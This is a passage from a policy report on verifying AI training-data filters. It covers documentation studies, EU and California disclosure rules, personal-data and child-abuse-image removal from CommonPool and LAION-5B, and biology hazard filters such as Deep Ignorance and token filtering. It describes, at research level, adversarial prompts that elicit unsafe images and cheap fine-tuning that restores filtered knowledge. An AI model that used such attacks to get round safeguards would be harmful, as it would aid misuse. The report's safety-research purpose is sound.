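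A larger study, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), scored 7,433 cards on how closely they followed Hugging Face's guidelines. The average score was 0.29 out of 1, and cards from companies averaged 0.34. The 100 most downloaded datasets had fuller cards, but even these contained little about dataset creation and use. More recently, *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found little coverage of privacy, legal matters and limitations in the data cards it examined, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that the model records it examined often lacked dataset declarations.

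Research papers contain more. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) searched 602 papers about mostly popular datasets for the information that Croissant records. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of 30 fields. More than 99% gave a name, description and creator, but fewer than a quarter gave collection dates. A language model extracted the information, and people checked its output for 102 of the papers.

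In those human checks, at least three people rated each extracted entry against the paper. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 on whether a dataset was live but only 0.46 on the description of preprocessing, the field where a developer would report a safety filter. So even when authors describe their filtering, careful readers can disagree about whether a summary of it is right. A number in a fixed field would leave less room for disagreement.

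Adoption figures can overstate how thoroughly datasets are documented. More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face have Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute. But Arda and colleagues explain that platforms can generate only the structural fields automatically from the files, and a person or a model has to supply the rest. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* shows authors which fields are missing, but a filled field can still be wrong.

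All of these studies covered data or models that their creators had chosen to share. A frontier developer may keep better internal records of its private corpus, since its engineers have to rerun and repair the pipeline, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it does.

### The European Union's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office published the template for this summary in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts. Developers first identify themselves, the model and the broad types of data. They then list their sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.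 Finally, they explain how they processed the data, including how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A description of a biology filter would fit best in that last part, but most hazardous biology content is legal. A developer could therefore complete the template properly without saying whether the corpus included, for example, a published paper on making a virus spread more easily.

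The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

Smaller developers had done better. The search found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model, and Blankvoort and colleagues scored each on up to 242 points. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 87% and 95%, partly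 because it uses only licensed data, about which the template requires little detail.

These scores measure how well a developer completed the template. The evaluators did not inspect any training data, so a neat but false summary could have scored well. Still, the Apertus result shows that a developer can fill in the template fully, which weakens any claim that the task is unworkable.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The January search therefore shows what large developers did before they could be fined, and they may behave differently now.

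### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and any use of synthetic data. Developers must also describe cleaning and other processing, which could include safety filtering.

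*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. An early version called for "a description" of the data. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators changed it to a high-level summary and accepted general ranges in place of exact counts. They also added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft.

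OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's short document names broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and data from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to Gemini, and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some about how it processed the data. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three descriptions was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, and they would be even less useful to someone certifying a biology filter.

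xAI, the developer of Grok, asked a federal court to block the law. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak, and that competitors would learn more from the summaries than consumers would. A confidential inspection would avoid most of this objection, because the developer would show its data to one certifier rather than to its rivals.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state's Attorney General could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, for a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they could win only an injunction or restitution. A full and honest summary, however, could give a copyright owner the evidence for a much larger claim. Shen and colleagues note that a developer may reasonably decide that not disclosing costs less.

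### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues use these laws to argue that data transparency often fails for three reasons, which they call fallacies. One is the specification gap, the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, people who want to know whether a model learned from their data need to be able to look it up, but no current policy gives them that right.

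The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether disclosures are present and true. Shen and colleagues compare AI developers' summaries of their training data to American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI developer's summary would be harder to check than a food label, because anyone can buy a carton of juice and test it, but the training data is on the developer's own computers.

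An accurate disclosure still leaves an impact gap if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. Consumers may not understand the summary, or may find that every good model was trained in much the same way. Companies can also disclose defensively. After a new American law on sesame labelling, more food makers listed sesame as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material is similarly defensive, since it would be true of almost any corpus.

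This argument is strongest against summaries meant for the public. Shen and colleagues see more promise in intermediaries who can analyse the data for everyone else, and a data steward would be one. Even an unverified statement has some value, because an employee or data supplier who knows it is false can report a specific false claim.

### How much access would confirm a biology filter?

Shen and colleagues sort transparency into two broad levels, documentation and access, which together contain five types. The table applies each type to a hypothetical developer's claim that it has removed text that would help someone make a virus more dangerous.

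| Type of transparency | What the outsider gets | What it shows about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information (1a) | A description of the contents and processing | The developer says it ran a filter |
| Supply-chain information (1b) | Suppliers, licences and collection methods | Which sources are likely to contain virology |
| Membership access (2a) | A yes or no answer on whether a given document is in the corpus | Whether known dangerous papers got through |
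| Subset access (2b) | Part of the data | How common hazardous text is in that part |
| Full access (2c) | All the data used | What is left in the whole corpus |

Documentation alone cannot confirm that a corpus was filtered as described. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify data processing by inspecting the source code. The code would show what the filter was supposed to do, but the developer might have left some sources unfiltered or changed the threshold for the final run.

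Membership access is more useful. A certifier could ask about several hundred papers that biologists consider dangerous, and each "yes" would be a definite failure. However, the test finds only documents that the certifier already knows about, and its results depend on what counts as a match. *MILD*, a proposal sent to the American standards agency NIST, would have developers disclose a hash for every training item so that people could check for copies without seeing the data. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one character does, so text that the developer had extracted from a PDF would not match the journal's own copy. Questioning the trained model is no substitute for membership access, because models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

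Membership access should be confidential too, like the blocklist, because anyone could submit a list of virology papers and see which ones were missing.

A random sample can reveal hazards that nobody thought to ask about. In the earlier example, one in 100,000 of the 97 billion documents is hazardous, and the filter catches 92% of the hazardous ones. A random sample of a million documents would contain about ten hazardous ones if the filter had never run, and about one if it had. The certifier would need its own classifier to find them and biologists to confirm them, but it could probably tell whether the filter had run at all.

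The sample has to be random, though, because a developer that picked the documents itself could pick clean ones. The certifier therefore needs to be able to draw from every file, which in practice means full access, even if it reads only a few. It also needs the filter itself and the documents the filter removed, neither of which is among Shen and colleagues' five types. Without the removed documents, it could count the hazards left in the corpus but could not calculate the filter's recall or see how much harmless biology the filter had removed.

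Even full access to the corpus would not prove that the developer trained the model on it. Proving that requires separate evidence from the training run, possibly cryptographic.

### A model entry

The corpus and all the figures in the entry below are invented. Croissant already has fields for the version, file hashes and origin, but the rest would need new ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Example Science Text, version 2.1.0, frozen on 1 February 2027 |
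| Files | 4,000 files, with a SHA-256 hash for each |
| Origin | Version 2.0.0, before hazard filtering; the developer keeps a copy for inspection |
| Sources filtered | All web pages, PDFs and code repositories in version 2.0.0 |
| Definition of hazard | Biology definition 3, shared with the certifier in confidence |
| Filter | Biology classifier 1.4, with a hash of its parameters |
| Threshold | Remove every document that scores 0.50 or more |
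| Result | 2,000,000,000 documents scanned; 1,218,400 removed; 1,998,781,600 left |
| Recall | 920 of 1,000 hazardous test documents caught: 92% (95% confidence interval 90–94%) |
| False positive rate | 600 of 1,000,000 harmless test documents flagged: 0.06% |
| Who measured the error rates | The certifier, using test documents the developer had not seen |
| Known gaps | No tests in languages other than English; no scan of text inside images |
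| Removed documents | In restricted storage, open to the certifier; no public list |
| Validity | These files only; the entry lapses if a hash changes or the developer adds a source |

A certifier could recompute the hashes, choose some files from version 2.0.0 and run classifier 1.4 on them at the stated threshold. The documents the classifier flags should be missing from version 2.1.0 and present in restricted storage. If they are not, the developer used a different filter, threshold or set of files from the one it declared.

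## Removing personal data and child sexual abuse images

Privacy law restricts what developers may do with personal data, and possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so developers have legal reasons to remove both, whatever they think about the risks of AI. Outsiders have tested how well the removal worked on two very large public image collections, CommonPool and LAION-5B.

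### How software finds personal data

Pattern matching takes the least computation of any method for finding personal data. Email addresses, payment-card numbers and American social security numbers have regular formats, so a program can search for them with short rules. This is fast enough for billions of documents, but a product code can look just like an identity number, and these rules can't find a sentence about someone's illness.

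A named-entity model labels the words in a text that refer to people, places, organisations and dates. It can find "Maria Lopez" without a list of names, but it gives the same label to a private citizen, a senator and a character in a novel.

A large language model can use the whole passage to identify personal data, so it could flag "the only midwife on the island lost her licence last spring", which identifies a person without a name or a number. It also costs far more per document, so a developer might run it only on documents that a cheaper method had already flagged. The cheaper method would miss the sentence about the midwife, so the model would never process it.

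The developer then has to delete, mask or replace what the software finds. Deleting the whole document protects the person best but loses the rest of the page. Masking puts a label such as "EMAIL" in place of an email address, which keeps the sentence readable, although the model may learn to produce the labels. Replacement substitutes an invented value in the same format. The text stays natural, but an auditor who finds a phone number in the cleaned corpus cannot tell whether the filter missed a real number or inserted an invented one, unless the developer kept a log.

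### What CommonPool still contained after cleaning

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers took from Common Crawl's archives and released in April 2023. They published links and captions, and each user downloads the images with a script that, by default, blurs every face a detector found. The researchers did not use any tool to remove personal details from the text.

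Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They extracted the text inside the images and ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with a named-entity model, on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and financial account numbers in about 1,800. Many of these detections were wrong, often because the tool mistook random digits for account numbers, so the auditors checked flagged entries by hand before counting them.

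The auditors found payment cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 possible matches. The auditors narrowed these to 805 that looked genuine, and then to 168 that they could match to a real person's online profile or news coverage. For the whole collection, that implies between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and some people have no public profile.

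Face detection is the best example of how a respectable error rate still produces many errors at this scale. CommonPool's curators had measured that their detector found 90.53% of faces (its recall) and that 75.87% of its detections were faces (its precision). Amazon's commercial detector did somewhat better, at 93.75% and 86.09%. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 of the images and looked at the 1,445 in which it found a face and the curators' detector found none. Of these, 854 showed a human face. They estimate that 100 to 119 million images in the full collection contain faces that the script does not blur.

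Most of the missed faces were small, and many would be hard to recognise. But 48 of the 854 images clearly showed a child under 13. If the sample is typical, the whole collection contains roughly 6 million such images. The estimates leave out any face that both detectors missed.

Blurring also leaves names in captions and the location data that cameras store inside image files. The auditors re-examined 5,000 images with location tags, and 28.6% of the tags gave precise coordinates. Users can switch the blurring off, and the table lists the position of each detected face, which makes the faces easy to cut out.

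The audit needed only a second detector and fewer than 1,500 manual checks to reveal a failure affecting 100 million images, which is encouraging for a certifier. But a steward that copied such a corpus to inspect it would probably take on legal duties to the people in it, including a duty to keep their data secure. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, imperfectly anonymised data is still personal data, even if it came from a public website. Inspecting the corpus on the developer's machines would at least avoid creating another copy to protect.

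### Why duplicates matter and deletion requests come too late

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word. Each time the model is trained on a passage, its parameters shift slightly towards predicting that passage. A phone number on 500 copied pages therefore gets 500 such shifts instead of one. Removing the copies makes the model much less likely to memorise the number.

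Deduplication does not rule out memorisation. A model can memorise a rare string after seeing it only a few times, and developers such as Reflection deliberately repeat their better pages. Duplicates are also easy to miss. Of the 168 résumés in the CommonPool audit, 20 had copies on other image-hosting sites, and if a site resizes an image, its ordinary file hash changes, so matching on that hash misses the copy. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing only some personal information may cause models to memorise what the filter leaves behind.

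People usually discover their photograph in a corpus after others have downloaded it. If they persuade the original website to take it down, the link in CommonPool's table stops working and later users do not get the picture, but anyone who downloaded it earlier still has it. When the auditors tried the links in April 2025, 21.4% failed, for this and many other reasons. Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller versions. The table's open licence, unlike BigScience's contracts, does not oblige anyone to replace an old copy.

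The original website may not be the only source, either. The auditors traced one social security number to a social media account, but the collection had copied it from another site that hosted a copy. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Each party could say another was responsible, and none could retrieve the copies already distributed. A steward that removes the records before anyone distributes the corpus avoids this problem, but only for the records it finds.

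### Matching images against lists of known abuse material

Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes computed from images they have already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A developer computes the hashes of its own images and removes any that match, without anyone having to look at them.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy still gets a similar value. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known system of this type. The user sets how similar two values must be to count as a match, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

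Neither type of hash finds images that nobody has reported before. To find those, researchers use classifiers or look for pictures that closely resemble known ones. Both methods produce only candidates, which somebody has to confirm.

Confirming that a file contains child sexual abuse material is legally difficult because possessing the material is a crime, so a curator who opens a suspect file to check it may be breaking the law. Governments therefore leave the work to a few bodies, which also limits how many people see pictures of real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search actively for abuse images, according to MyJoyOnline. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs a platform that detects known images on the web and sends removal notices. In the United States, companies report suspected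 material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a body established by Congress that passes the reports to the police.

The same laws hinder the testing of finished models, since a tester who accidentally produced an illegal image could be committing an offence. In November 2025 the British government announced a new legal defence for designated testers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities. The announcement concerned models, not their training data, so a data steward would still need to work through a body like the IWF.

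### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. Like CommonPool, it was a table of links and captions drawn from Common Crawl, and it had more than 5.85 billion entries. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. Before the release, LAION ran its own filters for illegal content. Its leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

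David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began the investigation after another researcher alerted him in September 2023 to suspicious keywords in image descriptions, Fortune (2023) reported. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes with classifiers and a search for similar images. The researchers did not view the pictures. They reported matches to NCMEC, and C3P confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

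The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. It covered just over 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and the researchers thought their count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) said it also regarded immediate deletion as a duty under the GDPR, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally give the owner of a faulty system time to fix it before publicising the fault. A steward's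 contract should specify who must be notified of illegal material, and how quickly.

The cleaning took from February to the summer of 2024. C3P and the IWF supplied their hash lists, and Thiel supplied hashes from the Stanford search. LAION could compare these with its own data without downloading a single image, because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023. It had done so for a different reason, to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind its links. LAION (2024) published the results of the matching:

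| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

The separate counts add up to more than 2,236, presumably because some links were on more than one list. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them.

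The original dataset included a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe, and nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.95. LAION then broadened its filtering by removing all 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had text that triggered a keyword filter. A stricter version left out 176 million entries, including most pornography. LAION released both versions on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, and required users to state their affiliation and accept conditions.

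The removals LAION describes explain at most 176 million of the roughly 300 million entries that disappeared between the two releases. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as a different way of counting, but a certifier would need to account for every missing entry.

### LAION-5B as a precedent for a data steward

The LAION case is the nearest precedent for a third-party safety check on training data. Outside experts found a hazard in the dataset, LAION withdrew it, and specialist bodies provided the means to clean it. Conditions were unusually favourable. The material was already illegal, and analysts had spent years identifying examples. The dataset was public, so Stanford did not need LAION's permission to search it. LAION also wanted to cooperate, and would have faced legal trouble if it had not.

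The outside bodies supplied the lists, but LAION ran the matching and announced the outcome. No outside body is publicly known to have repeated the matching and certified the result.

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. The figure excludes images that those organisations had never seen, and exact matching would also miss a resized copy of a known image. The table suggests that a steward relying on exact hash lists alone would have missed roughly half of the 2,236 links. The 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the IWF produced at most 1,147 matches between them, and the other links came to light only through Thiel's list, which drew on a wider set of methods. LAION's broader filter gives some protection against unknown images, but nobody has published its recall.

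Stanford also reported its findings only after developers had been training on LAION-5B for over a year. The dataset was then unavailable for eight months. LAION urged users to delete or clean their copies but could not force them to.

LAION gave users a safe way to clean old copies of its dataset. Publishing the 2,236 illegal links would have created a directory of abuse material. Instead, users can compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every link that is missing from the new version. The missing links include tens of millions of harmless ones, which hide the illegal ones. A steward with a confidential list of hazardous documents could use the same method.

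Models trained on the old version were harder to deal with. Stanford recommended that developers retire these models and stop distributing them where feasible. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect existing copies.

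Removing illegal images from one dataset did not remove any copies in related datasets. CommonPool comes from the same web archive as LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially, but Fortune reported that Stanford had scanned only LAION's data. A steward that finds illegal images should also alert the curators of similar collections.

### Discoveries by Amazon and in the NudeNet dataset

Several large developers now search their own training data for abuse images. Google and OpenAI say they have found and reported potential material, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star. Meta and Anthropic also search, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data.

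NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and the vast majority came from Amazon. The company had compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images and said it removed the matches before training. Almost all the matches came from external sources, including the public web.

These reports were of little use to the police. Amazon could not say where the images came from, and NCMEC described the reports as impossible to act on. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, they included neither the file nor its hash. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Good provenance records help the police as well as the certifier. LAION's table had faults, but it recorded a link for every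 image, so investigators could trace the pictures to the sites that hosted them.

Amazon also said that it had deliberately set its matching loosely and that a high percentage of its reports were false positives, so it is unclear how much abuse material its data contained. A loose setting makes sense for cleaning, because losing a few harmless pictures does a developer almost no harm, but much less sense for reporting, because false reports waste the time of people looking for children in danger. A steward could use a loose setting to delete images and a strict one to decide which to report.

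The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box for anything connected with generative AI, and Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn points out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, but newspapers and senators took the figures as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. The mistake came to light only months later, because journalists asked questions.

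NCMEC openly criticised Amazon even though Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board. A certifier run by a cooperative of developers would have the same conflict of interest.

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build filters that detect nudity. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images, about one in a thousand, showed known or suspected abuse or other harmful material involving minors. C3P had not searched for abuse images that it did not already know. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P identified more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. A steward should therefore check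 the data used to train its own filters before using them on other people's data.

The US Congress' proposed *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would have the standards agency NIST develop a common framework for detecting, removing and reporting child sexual abuse images in training datasets. Its sponsors say in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that it would encourage developers to look for known material.

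### Clean training images do not guarantee safe output

An image generator trained on a perfectly clean corpus might still be unsafe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same model on about 8 million images and changing only the share that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. The unsafe categories included violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

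| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original data, cut unsafe output by only about a fifth and did not measurably reduce picture quality. Ordinary prompts would not have revealed any difference between the models.

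Because the classifier may have missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean corpus from images that four different classifiers all rated safe. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They think the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, which is plausible, although the experiment does not prove it. Most of their training images were generated by other AI models. When they used filtered photographs and other real images from the web, the unsafe output rate was higher, at 23.1%.

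Part of the remaining risk came from the text encoder, a separate model that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Replacing the usual encoder with one trained for safety lowered unsafe output to 9.6%. Developers often use a ready-made encoder that got its abilities from earlier training on other data, so a certifier who inspected only the image corpus would not examine that data.

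The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of output was unsafe for a corpus of 8 million and 26.2% for a corpus of 1 million. A certificate should therefore give the estimated share of unsafe images left in the corpus as well as the count. If a developer later trains on only part of a certified corpus, the share may change.

Fine-tuning then undid much of the benefit. The researchers trained each model further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output from the model trained on the clean corpus rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, more than the unfiltered model had produced before fine-tuning. That model was still safer than the most contaminated model after both were fine-tuned, but the gap between them shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the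 models better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

None of this measures the effect of child abuse images, which the researchers could not legally use. Stanford's report on LAION-5B suggested that such images probably influence a model, but that a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Some people have therefore proposed removing all pictures of children from training data. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, found that this gives only limited protection and that people can get around it. Removing known abuse images is still necessary because it stops developers from possessing and copying records of real crimes, but it would not allow a steward to certify that a model cannot produce new abuse images.

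## Removing hazardous technical text

Text that could help someone make a weapon has no publicly known equivalent of the hash lists for abuse images. Most such text is legal, and much of it comes from ordinary scientific journals. A paper on how a virus adapts to a new host can be as useful to a vaccine designer as to an attacker. A filter therefore has to classify each document by its subject, and experts can disagree about which documents to remove.

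### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of such a filter. The researchers wanted to train a language model that lacked "proxy" knowledge about biological threats, meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. They took their definition from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Its creators had also collected 24,453 biology papers containing this proxy knowledge.

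The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To make it, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that appeared too often in other biology papers. A document with fewer than two of the remaining terms stays in the corpus. This step needs only simple text searches, so running it on more than 400 million documents took little compute. The list was broad, though, and even included "bioinformatics".

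Documents with two or more terms can then go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge can also appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added these to the examples.

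The researchers concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. A much more lenient version used the classifier throughout, with its threshold raised from about 0.01 to 0.5, and removed only 0.94% in the main part and 2.02% in the final stage.

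Building and running the weak filter took 0.61% as much computation as training the model. Using the classifier throughout raised this to 0.83%.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and then gave them knowledge tests. Random guessing would score 25% on each test in the table.

| Filter | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, no options shown | General knowledge |
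|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. For the next column, the researchers showed the model only the question and measured which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, where they could not use clues from the other options. Their higher multiple-choice scores may therefore come partly from guessing based on such clues.

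### How much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filter

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the proxy papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for the whole run, whereas other safeguards for open-weight models had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, as an ordinary user might. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. It did not give the filtered models any of the biology knowledge they had never learned.

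However, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimated in October 2026 that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. One full fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Suitable data could be the larger expense. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time on a similar collection. But such a filter removes documents that were already public, so a patient attacker with some biological training could look for them again.

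The documents a filter removes form a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning a model on hazardous text. The researchers chose not to release their removed documents, although these contained only proxy knowledge. Anyone who keeps removed documents for a certifier to inspect must guard them more closely than the corpus.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text. A page about a hydroponic farm might contain one sentence on bacteria, and a document filter has to keep or delete the entire page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

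The researchers first needed examples of medical tokens. To find them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule lets the method label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only its last word. Running the autoencoder on an entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier.

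The more effective version of token filtering replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods had more effect on larger models. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in other subjects.

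Token filtering also made it easier to teach models when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A second group found that token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering when it measured resistance to fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about one billion parameters and counted how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Compared with document filtering,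 token filtering leaves a model with far less medical knowledge at first, but an attacker needs only about twice as much text to train that knowledge in. For an open-weight model, resistance to fine-tuning matters more than the initial gap in knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi raised the number to 2.09 million tokens by adding active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. A developer who wanted to do this with hazardous biology would need the removed documents throughout training, so a steward could not simply withhold them.

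### Anthropic's experiment

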